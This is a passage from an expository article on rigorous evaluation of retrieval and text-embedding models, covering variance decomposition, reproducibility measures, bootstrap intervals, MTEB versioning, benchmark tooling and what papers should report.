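Here $\mu$ is the average of all 20,000 scores. The query effect $\tau_i$ is the average score on query $i$ minus $\mu$, and $\alpha_j$, $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_l$ are the corresponding effects of the three components. An interaction is the average score for a combination of components minus the sum of $\mu$ and their separate effects. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the part of each score that the other terms don't explain. Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over all scores shows how much of the total variation comes from each source.

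| Source of variation (TREC 8, average precision) | Sum of squares | Share of total | Share of variation between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 820.99 | 86.8% | – |
| Stop list | 9.89 | 1.0% | 27% |
| Stemmer | 4.16 | 0.4% | 11% |
| Ranking model | 5.16 | 0.5% | 14% |
| Stop list × ranking model | 17.01 | 1.8% | 47% |
| Other interactions | 0.21 | 0.0% | 1% |
| Unexplained | 88.20 | 9.3% | – |

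Most of the variation comes from some queries being harder than others. Developers control only the variation between systems, and the ranking model alone accounts for just 14% of that. Almost half of it comes from the interaction between stop list and ranking model, so the best ranking model here depends on the stop list.

The 2017 paper extended the grid to 612 systems, combining six stop-list options, six stemming options and 17 ranking models. It used 100 queries on news (TREC 7 and 8) and 100 on a collection of 1.7 million web pages (TREC 9 and 10). The table gives each component's effect size in average precision.

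| Effect size ($\omega^2$) | News | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Stop list | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| Stemmer | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| Ranking model | 0.047 | 0.088 |
| Stop list × ranking model | 0.117 | 0.092 |

These effect sizes compare each component only with the unexplained variation, ignoring the queries and the other components, so they are not shares of the total variance. On TREC 8, for example, the stop list had an effect size of 0.099 but accounted for 1% of the total variance. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one. Effect sizes also depend on the metric. With nDCG over the whole ranking, the interaction between stop list and ranking model rises to 0.275 on news and 0.297 on the web.

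The result also depends on which options are in the grid. Whether a system used a stop list made a big difference, but which stop list it used mattered much less. Without one, BM25 and several other models did badly, while Dirichlet hardly changed on news. One possible reason is that the classic BM25 formula gives a negative weight to words that occur in more than half of the documents. If every system in the grid had used a stop list, the interaction would probably have been much smaller. Ferro and Silvello kept the ranking models' default settings, so tuning them might also change the result.

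A non-significant interaction doesn't prove that two components work independently. In the news experiment, the interaction between stemmer and ranking model was not significant, but Ferro and Silvello calculated that their test had only about a 10% chance of detecting it. Their analysis also can't separate the effect of a system being good at some queries and bad at others from the remaining unexplained variation. That would require repeated measurements that differ, and a system gives the same result every time it runs a query.

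Full grids quickly take a lot of compute, since six pipeline settings with three options each require 729 runs per method. For embedding models, however, most of the compute usually goes into producing the vectors. Once an evaluator has stored them, trying different similarity measures, tie rules or classifiers takes little extra compute. Changing the instruction, the length limit or the text preparation means embedding everything again.

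### Is the rerun really the old method?

A crossed design requires running the old method in a new pipeline, often with newly written code. If that code is faulty, the old method gets a low score and the new one appears better. Researchers usually check the rerun by comparing its average score with the published one, and accept it if the two are close. Breuer, Ferro and colleagues (2020) proposed stricter checks in *How to Measure the Reproducibility of System-oriented IR Experiments*.

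Two of these compare the rankings themselves. *Kendall's rank correlation* takes every pair of documents and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This version assumes that there are no ties and that both rankings contain the same documents, but real search results often contain different ones. Breuer and colleagues therefore merge the two lists, number the documents, and compare the two sequences of numbers. But if the original ranking is $d_1, d_2, d_3$ and the rerun returns $d_1, d_2, d_4$, the sequences are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. Both are in ascending order, so the correlation is a perfect 1 even though a third of the results differ.

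*Rank-biased overlap* handles different documents better. Let $A_k$ be the share of documents that the two top-$k$ lists have in common. Then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\phi)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \phi^{k-1} A_k$$

where $\phi$ controls how much the top of the ranking matters. With $\phi = 0.8$, the value in the study, swapping the first two results lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.80. Swapping the second and third lowers it to 0.92, and swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it to 0.996.

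The *root mean square error* (RMSE) compares the score of each query:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_j - M'_j\right)^2}$$

Here $M_j$ and $M'_j$ are the original and reproduced scores on query $j$. If two queries originally scored 0.2 and 0.8 and now score 0.8 and 0.2, the average is still 0.5, but the RMSE is 0.6.

Finally, the *effect ratio* asks whether the improvement over a baseline came out again:

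$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{average improvement in the rerun}}{\text{average improvement in the original}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the rerun produced the same improvement, 0.5 means half of it, and zero or less means the new method no longer beats the baseline. Because the ratio doesn't depend on the level of the scores, Breuer and colleagues pair it with DeltaRI, the original percentage improvement minus the reproduced one. If the original scores went from 0.30 to 0.33 and the reproduced ones from 0.40 to 0.43, the effect ratio is 1, but the relative improvement has fallen from 10% to 7.5%.

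To test these measures, Breuer and colleagues reimplemented two systems from a 2017 evaluation. Both train a classifier on articles that assessors have already judged for a query, then use it to rank New York Times articles. The baseline learns from one older collection and the improved system from two. They deliberately varied details that a paper might leave out. The table shows three of their reruns, and all scores are based on average precision over 50 queries. The first four columns of numbers describe the baseline, and the effect ratio describes the improvement over it.

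| Rerun | Average precision | Kendall | Rank-biased overlap | RMSE | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.371 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different regularization | 0.372 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 0.061 | 0.74 |
| Common words excluded | 0.357 | 0.008 | 0.56 | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| Training stopped far too early | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.403 | 1.05 |

The first rerun's average score is almost identical to the original, so most researchers would accept it. But its rankings are quite different, and it shows only 74% of the original improvement. The last rerun barely works, yet its effect ratio is close to perfect because the improved system beat the baseline by about the same amount as in the original. Either the average score or the effect ratio could mislead someone who looked only at that measure.

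*repro_eval* (Breuer, Ferro and colleagues, 2021) is a Python package that calculates all of these measures. It is meant for researchers who reimplement a system from an incomplete description, try several variants and want to know which is closest to the original. Picking the variant with the closest average score would favour the first rerun in the table. The package requires the original ranked results, but many papers publish only scores. If the original team has released its embeddings, comparing the vectors directly is an even stricter test. Sanchez and Dehnad did this when they checked whether their stored vectors included titles.

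Maistro, Breuer and colleagues (2023), in *An in-depth investigation on the behavior of measures to quantify reproducibility*, simulated more than three million imperfect reruns by swapping or replacing documents in a ranking. They concluded that a single score can't show whether a rerun is close enough to the original, partly because the same changes produce different scores depending on the original ranking. Moving the relevant documents from the top half of a list to the bottom half reduced rank-biased overlap to 0 if the original ranking was perfect, but only to 0.56 if it was more realistic. Errors can also cancel out, so a rerun that misses some relevant documents but ranks others higher may have nearly the right score on every query.

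Maistro and colleagues suggest dividing the RMSE by the largest possible error. If a query originally scored 0.9, the rerun could be off by up to 0.9, so an error of 0.15 is 17% of the maximum. If it scored 0.5, the same error is 30%. This makes results easier to compare between systems, but they still depend on the metric. The study didn't test the effect ratio.

A rerun that copies the original experiment's confound can still get a perfect effect ratio. Dividing the gain within one pipeline by the published gain is more informative. In case 1 of the invented example, this gives 1.4/3.0, or 0.47, in the new pipeline and 0.20 in the old one.

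### What a confidence interval covers

Even a fair comparison could give a different result with other queries, and the paired bootstrap estimates how much the result would vary. It first calculates the difference between the two methods' scores on each query, which removes most of the effect of query difficulty, the largest source of variation on TREC 8. It then draws a new set of queries at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference. After several thousand draws, the range of the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

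Suppose a test has four queries, on which the new method's lead is 6, 2, 0 and −4 points, an average of 1.0. There are only 256 ways to draw four queries with replacement, so we can list them all. One draw might be 6, 6, 0 and −4, with an average of 2.0. The middle 95% of the averages run from −2.5 to 4.5, and in 35% of the draws the new method has no average lead. These four queries therefore can't show which method is better. With 400 queries and the same mix of differences, the interval would shrink to about 0.65 to 1.35.

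Now suppose that the new method's documents included titles and the old method's didn't, and that this adds 2 points to its score on every query. The average lead becomes 3.0 and the interval becomes 2.65 to 3.35. The interval is as narrow as before and further from zero, so the result looks more convincing, although two thirds of the lead comes from the titles. More queries would narrow the interval around this inflated lead. A significance test assesses whether the difference could be due to the choice of queries, so it cannot detect a confound that is present in every query.

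Whether a real difference reaches significance also depends on the metric. When Ferro and Silvello applied a paired bootstrap test to pairs of their TREC 8 systems, the difference was significant in 47% of the pairs with average precision, 38% with nDCG@20, and 24% with a metric that depends mostly on the first few results. Choosing the metric after seeing such test outcomes would be another form of p-hacking.

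### Repeating the training

The bootstrap resamples queries but treats both models as fixed, so it can't show how much the scores would vary if the models were trained again with different random seeds. That variation matters when the claim is about a training method. Reimers and Gurevych (2017) measured it in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* for networks that label words in a text. For two leading systems that find names, changing only the seed could move the score by about one point, enough to make the same system look either state-of-the-art or mediocre. Reimers and Gurevych recommend training each system several times and comparing the distributions of scores.

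The effect is similar for sentence embeddings. SimCSE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.79 points over ten seeds. If two teams each train it once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $0.79 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 1.1 points. If the scores are normally distributed, more than a third of such pairs of scores will differ by at least one point, even though the method is the same. If each team instead averages its scores over ten seeds, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.35 points.

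Using the same seed for both methods doesn't remove the effect of chance, because the methods may use the random numbers for different things, and a lucky seed for one can be unlucky for the other. A more complete analysis resamples both seeds and queries. Resampling doesn't remove confounds, however, because every run of the new method may use the same favourable pipeline.

### Is an average over many datasets significant?

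Researchers have no agreed way to test whether a gain comes from the method. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that BEIR's datasets differ so much in their numbers of queries, documents and judgements that a significance test on the plain average would not be meaningful. If researchers instead test each dataset separately, 18 independent tests at the 5% level have a 60% chance of producing at least one significant difference between two equally good models.

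They propose a random-effects meta-analysis, a technique for combining separate studies. It treats each dataset as a study with its own true gain and calculates a weighted average:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + T^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the measured gain on dataset $i$, $v_i$ is the squared standard error of that gain, and $T^2$ is the variance of the true gains between datasets. Suppose a model gains 5.0 points on a small dataset, with a standard error of 2.0, and 0.5 points on a large one, with a standard error of 0.1. The plain average is 2.75 points. If the true gains vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points, the meta-analysis gives 2.0 points. If they don't vary at all, it gives 0.51. All three summaries are defensible, so researchers have to decide what they want the average to mean before they can test it.

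Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on a hybrid system that averages the normalized scores of Contriever and SPLADE. It reaches 0.485 on BEIR, compared with 0.448 for Contriever and 0.477 for SPLADE. In the meta-analysis, the hybrid was significantly better than both overall, but it was significantly better in only 14 of 29 individual comparisons with SPLADE and 16 of 29 with Contriever.

BEIR has 18 datasets, so the 29 comparisons probably come from counting the 12 forums in one of them, CQADupStack, separately. The comparisons have fairly similar weights, so these forums would make up about 40% of the result, while CQADupStack makes up less than 6% of BEIR's usual average. FEVER and Climate-FEVER also overlap, since both search about 5.4 million Wikipedia passages, so a model's results on the two are not fully independent evidence.

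Another option is to resample whole datasets, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen did in 2026 to see how stable their rankings of embedding models were. This shows whether a lead depends on a few datasets. Using the result to predict performance on new tasks assumes that the benchmark's datasets are a random sample of such tasks, but the benchmark's creators chose them, often because they were available.

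## What do shared evaluation pipelines fix, and what do they leave open?

A crossed design takes a lot of work, so researchers rarely run one for every new claim. They can avoid many confounds by evaluating all their models with the same software, which for embedding models is usually MTEB.

### How MTEB keeps scores comparable

An MTEB score depends on four things that can change over time. Chung and colleagues explain how the maintainers keep track of each one:

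| What can change | What MTEB records | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A version of the evaluation procedure | A new way of sampling texts |
| Dataset | A fixed revision, usually on the hosting site Hugging Face | Corrected labels or removed duplicates |
| Model | A particular set of weights, or a version of a commercial service | New weights under the same name |
| Code | The version of the MTEB package | A corrected calculation |

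Suppose the maintainers correct some labels in a classification test. Model A's score rises from 80% to 82%, but model B, which scored 81% on the old labels, is not retested. Without version numbers, A would seem to have overtaken B.

MTEB also fixes the random seeds for clustering and classification. Chung and colleagues say that the same versions of the dataset, model and package will give identical results on any machine. That is slightly too optimistic, because other libraries and the number format can also affect a score.

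MTEB runs each model using code called its reference implementation. According to MTEB's *Adding a Model*, contributors declare the exact revision of the weights, the length limit, the similarity measure, any prompts and the training datasets. If the model has a paper, they also confirm that they have reproduced its results on at least one benchmark. This check should catch a missing prefix, but an implementation could reproduce the paper's results on a retrieval benchmark and still use the wrong instruction for clustering.

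Contributors to MTEB now send result files to a public repository as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before the maintainers accept it. MTEB no longer accepts scores that developers publish on their own models' pages. MTEB's *Submit Results* warns contributors that reviewers may ask about suspicious scores or possible data leakage. Reviewers are more likely to notice an implausibly high score than one that is two points too low.

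The repository also keeps unusual runs separate from a model's main results. *MVEB* explains that a team testing shortened vectors, for example, can file the results under a named experiment.

Other researchers can reuse the stored scores, but the scores are incomplete. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) took its scores from the repository, which had only an average over languages for some tasks, so the researchers ran those tasks themselves. The repository also had no scores for commercial models on WebFAQ, a task with more than 100,000 examples per language. WebFAQ was too large to run on those models, so the study compared fewer models on it.

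### What did version 2 change?

MTEB (2025) released version 2 of its package in October 2025. Years of contributions had made the old code hard to maintain, and researchers wanted to test models that handle images, as well as search systems that don't use embeddings. Retrieval and reranking tasks now share one format, and a single function, `mteb.evaluate`, replaces an object that did too much.

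Several changes make it easier to check results. The package can now save a retrieval model's score for each document it returns. Another researcher can use the saved scores to try a different tie rule or corrected relevance judgements without running the model again. Every task also comes with statistics such as the number of unique texts and the length of the shortest one. Statistics like these would have revealed the duplicates and empty documents in BRIGHT. In the announcement's example, the shortest document has a length of zero.

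MTEB's new results cache skips any task that already has a score and can download published scores. This saves a lot of compute, but a table can then mix scores from different versions of the MTEB package, so MTEB now records the version separately for each part of a dataset, such as each language.

Version 2 still leaves important choices to the model's developers. It supplies a document's title and body both joined and separately, so developers can use either form. They can also replace the standard search step with their own index if their model needs one.

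### Pyserini and SuiteEval

The search toolkit Pyserini leaves less work to the user. Kamalloo and colleagues used it to make their results for five models on BEIR reproducible with two commands, which users can copy from a web page.

For BM25 on BioASQ, the first command specifies a ready-made index and a set of test queries, and gives title and body equal weight. Pyserini downloads the index, searches it and saves up to 1,000 results per query. The second command compares these results with the relevance judgements and prints nDCG@10. Users don't prepare the documents, so they can't accidentally prepare them differently. But the index contains any mistakes its builders made, and rerunning the commands won't reveal them.

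The same team set up a BEIR leaderboard that standardizes a later step, scoring. Researchers upload their ranked results, and the server calculates the scores. It also removes each query from its own results, so all submissions are scored the same way on ArguAna. The server can't check how the researchers produced the rankings.

*SuiteEval* (Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2026) addresses how researchers choose datasets and average scores. The software supports five benchmarks, including BEIR, BRIGHT and MS MARCO. Researchers write one function that builds their search system, and SuiteEval runs it on every dataset in the chosen benchmark by default, with the official metrics and averaging method.

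SuiteEval also makes full coverage more practical. It builds one index for each document collection, uses it for every test on that collection, and then deletes it. For MS MARCO, the 2019 and 2020 TREC tests share an index, which SuiteEval replaces before the 2022 test. In a BM25 tuning experiment on BEIR, this approach cut disk use from 22.9 to 4.9 gigabytes.

| Tool | What the researcher supplies | What the tool fixes |
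|---|---|---|
| Pyserini's two commands | The name of a reference model and dataset | Everything from the index to the score |
| BEIR leaderboard | Ranked results | Judgements and scoring |
| SuiteEval | A search system | Datasets, metrics and averaging |
| MTEB | A model and its settings | Task and dataset versions, and scoring |

SuiteEval's users can still define their own group of datasets in a few lines of code, which can reintroduce the problem that the official groups solve. The paper's example combines three TREC tests and averages them with the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results more than the ordinary mean. If one system scores 0.80 and 0.20 on two tests and another scores 0.48 on both, the first wins on the ordinary mean (0.50 to 0.48) but loses on the geometric mean (0.40 to 0.48).

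### Shared mistakes and software updates

A shared tool can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it, as Tevatron did with the titled version of MS MARCO. A score is therefore better supported when independently written programs reproduce it than when several teams get it by running the same code.

A mistake can also come from a library that the evaluation software relies on. When Qin and Xie loaded the model pplx-embed-v1-4b for Agent Retrieval Bench, the Transformers library displayed a warning to switch on a tokenizer correction. Their evaluation code didn't pass that setting on, so they marked the model's scores as provisional. Other teams that load the model with the same library version and without the correction could get the same scores, and the agreement would be misleading.

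Updates to a shared pipeline can also break existing code. Under the usual numbering system, a change from version 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 should only fix errors, a change to 1.5.0 should only add features, and changes that break existing code should wait for 2.0.0. MTEB's maintainers didn't always follow this rule while expanding the benchmark to more languages. Chung and colleagues accept the criticism and say they now take more care to keep new versions compatible with old ones.

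An update to the package could change a default and alter a score without any error message, which is harder to notice than an update that stops old code from running. A team that updates the package halfway through a project should therefore rerun at least one earlier model to check that its score is the same.

### Can a commercial model change behind a fixed name?

Researchers can download an open model and keep the exact weights, but a commercial service only returns vectors for the text they send. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that MTEB's maintainers have to trust the company to keep serving the same model.

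*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change in language models that organisations use as a service. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Customers may see no sign of either in the responses. For an embedding service, a switch from FP32 to BF16 would be version drift, and new weights would be product drift.

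There is little public evidence on how often this happens with embeddings. In *Has text-embedding-3-small changed?* (2026), an OpenAI forum user reported quite different results for short English phrases after three days in March. The reply was that the embedding models had not changed in quite some time and that the user should check their own code.

A single comparison can't settle such a question, because the service may not return the same vector every time. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, another forum user reports that sending the same title to the same model twice in a row produced clearly different vectors about a quarter of the time. In the user's example, the cosine similarity was 0.968, or an angle of about 14 degrees. This is one user's report about one text, but it suggests a better check, which is to embed a few dozen texts several times, store the vectors,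 and repeat this some months later. If the vectors from the two dates differ much more than those from the same day, something has probably changed.

### Training on the benchmark's datasets

Even when a shared pipeline runs every model correctly, a model trained on data similar to the benchmark's can have an advantage. Many benchmark datasets have a training part and a test part. A model trained on the training part hasn't seen the test answers, but it has been trained on the same kind of question, so its score is weaker evidence of how well it would do on a new task.

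MTEB reports a zero-shot score alongside the results:

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of the benchmark's datasets that the model trained on, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the total number. E5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95% on the newer English benchmark, which has 41 tasks, so it trained on data from about two of them.

The leaderboard initially showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% and models whose training data was unknown. Users objected that this punished honesty, because developers could keep a model in the table by not disclosing an overlap. The maintainers replaced the filter with a less strict one. *MVEB* also marks models with undisclosed training data as "NA" instead of giving them 100%. Of its 33 models, 11 have no known overlap, 15 have some, and 7 have developers who didn't disclose enough to tell.

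Even a score of 100% doesn't rule out related training data. *MVEB* attributes the strong results of X-CLIP, a video model, on the Kinetics datasets to training on Kinetics videos. The benchmark includes a Kinetics task, yet the paper's overlap table gives X-CLIP 100%. The measure also counts all overlaps equally, whether the shared dataset made up most of the training data or hardly any of it.

### The same settings for every model, or each model's own?

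Researchers disagree about whether a fair benchmark should run every model with identical settings or as its developers recommend. Agent Retrieval Bench uses the same instruction settings for every model, while MTEB allows the settings each model's developers recommend.

Qin and Xie gave none of their embedding models an instruction, although some come with recommended ones. This prevents developers from gaining by finding a wording that happens to suit the benchmark, and the evaluators don't have to decide how much effort to spend on each model. The setup is also easy to describe and repeat. The results are useful to someone who plans to swap models in an existing system without rewriting its inputs.

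A shared pipeline may make some models do worse than they would in normal use. Qin and Xie say that their results don't represent each model's best configuration. Their top three embedding models have very similar scores, so a model that depends heavily on its instruction could be ranked wrongly. In Sanchez and Dehnad's tests, instructions changed one model's score by 11.6 points and another's by less than one.

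The case for using each model's recommended settings is strongest when identical settings would put models in conditions they were never trained for. *MVEB* tests models that process a video as a series of still frames. Some accept only a fixed number of frames, such as 8, while others take up to 64. *MVEB* uses each model's declared settings because a common frame count would have given about half of the models input they weren't trained on. It also passes instructions only to models trained to use them.

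Scores at recommended settings can still reflect how much information a model gets as well as how good it is. *MVEB* measured this by varying the number of frames for five models on seven tasks with longer clips. On a task about cooking videos, the average score rose from 15.9 with one frame to 45.4 with 64. eBind, which normally uses 8 frames, gained only about a point on average over the seven tasks, from 45.6 with 8 frames to 46.7 with 64. Other models improved more steadily as they got more frames. Part of a gap between an 8-frame model and a 64-frame model may therefore come from the number of frames.

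An invented example shows how the two approaches can produce opposite winners:

| Model | No instruction | Recommended instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 65 |
| B | 61 | 62 |

Model B is the better choice for a system that can't add instructions, and Model A is better for anyone who can follow the documentation. Neither column is enough to support a claim about a new training method if the models also differ in their training data or base model.

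In practice, nobody makes every setting identical. Qin and Xie use the last token's vector for four of their models and the mean of the token vectors for one, because each model was built for its own pooling rule. The models' length limits also differ, with some at 32,768 tokens and others at 40,960. The disagreement is about which settings belong to the model and which belong to the evaluator. Pooling clearly belongs to the model, but instructions are harder to place because developers train with them and users often write their own.

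For a general leaderboard, scores obtained with the recommended settings make more sense as the main result, because most users will at least try to follow the documentation. A second score without instructions would show how much a model depends on them.

### Reporting a range of scores

A benchmark can also run each model with many reasonable settings and report how the scores vary. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend this for instructions, and suggest publishing either the whole distribution of scores or a measure of sensitivity next to the usual score. Developers could reduce this sensitivity by training models to be robust to different wordings, or by allowing only a few fixed prompts, as the Jina v5 models do.

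*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) takes a similar approach to the test texts, reporting each model's original score next to its mean and standard deviation over three runs on altered texts. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, four of the models scored between 90.9 and 92.4 on the original texts and between 79.6 and 87.6 on the altered ones. The model with the lowest original score came second on the altered texts. The standard deviations were between 0.2 and 1.3 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the whole eight-point range.

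A range of scores is more informative than a single score, but the evaluator has to decide which settings to include. Including many unsuitable instructions will make a model with one fixed prefix look unreliable, even if its users would never change the prefix. The best summary also depends on the user. The median is a reasonable guide for someone who will write one instruction and keep it, but someone who will test five on their own labelled data can expect to do better than the median.

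Testing different instruction wordings takes much more computation when the documents need the instruction as well as the queries. BioASQ has 500 queries and 14.9 million documents. If only the queries take an instruction, testing 40 wordings requires 20,000 query embeddings and one embedding of each document. If the documents take it too, the same test requires almost 600 million document embeddings. Benchmarks could therefore start with models that put instructions only on queries, or use smaller document collections for this test.

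### What should a paper report?

A paper needs to give at least the following details for another team to reproduce a score. Each would have prevented or exposed a problem in earlier research.

| What to report | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact revision of the model, or the name of the service and the date | The forum user had no way to tell whether text-embedding-3-small had changed |
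| Dataset and task versions, with a score for every dataset | Papers averaged over different selections of 11 to 15 BEIR datasets |
| The text each model receives, including titles, cleaning and length limit | Missing titles gave a commercial model an apparent lead of 2.7 points |
| The exact instruction for queries and for documents, or a statement that there was none | BGE models scored far below their published results on MTEB |
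| Pooling, normalization, similarity measure and number format | A reranker beat its competitor in BF16 and lost to it in FP32 |
| Exact or approximate search, the rule for ties, and whether a query can retrieve itself | CapsE seemed 61% better than ConvE because ties favoured the correct answer |
| The metric and how the paper combines subsets | A whitened model seemed 1.7 points better than Sentence-BERT but was 2.2 points worse under the same averaging rule |
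| Versions of the evaluation package and the main libraries | A new version of pandas gave two runs of the same test entirely different questions |
| The settings of each baseline, and whether its score was copied or rerun | A weak BM25 baseline made DPR's lead on TriviaQA 11.9 points instead of 2.5 |
| For newly trained models, the hyperparameters, seeds and number of trials for each method | Ten SimCSE runs that differed only in the seed varied by 2.6 points |

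Most of this fits in an appendix. Qin and Xie list each model's revision, pooling rule, similarity measure, vector size and length limit in a short table, and print a template of the text they give the models for each piece of code. Such a template is more useful than a description like "we used the title and body" because it also shows the order of the fields and the separators between them.

Authors should also publish the ranked results for each query. Without them, nobody could have noticed that one of Breuer and colleagues' reruns almost matched the original's average score but ranked the documents quite differently.
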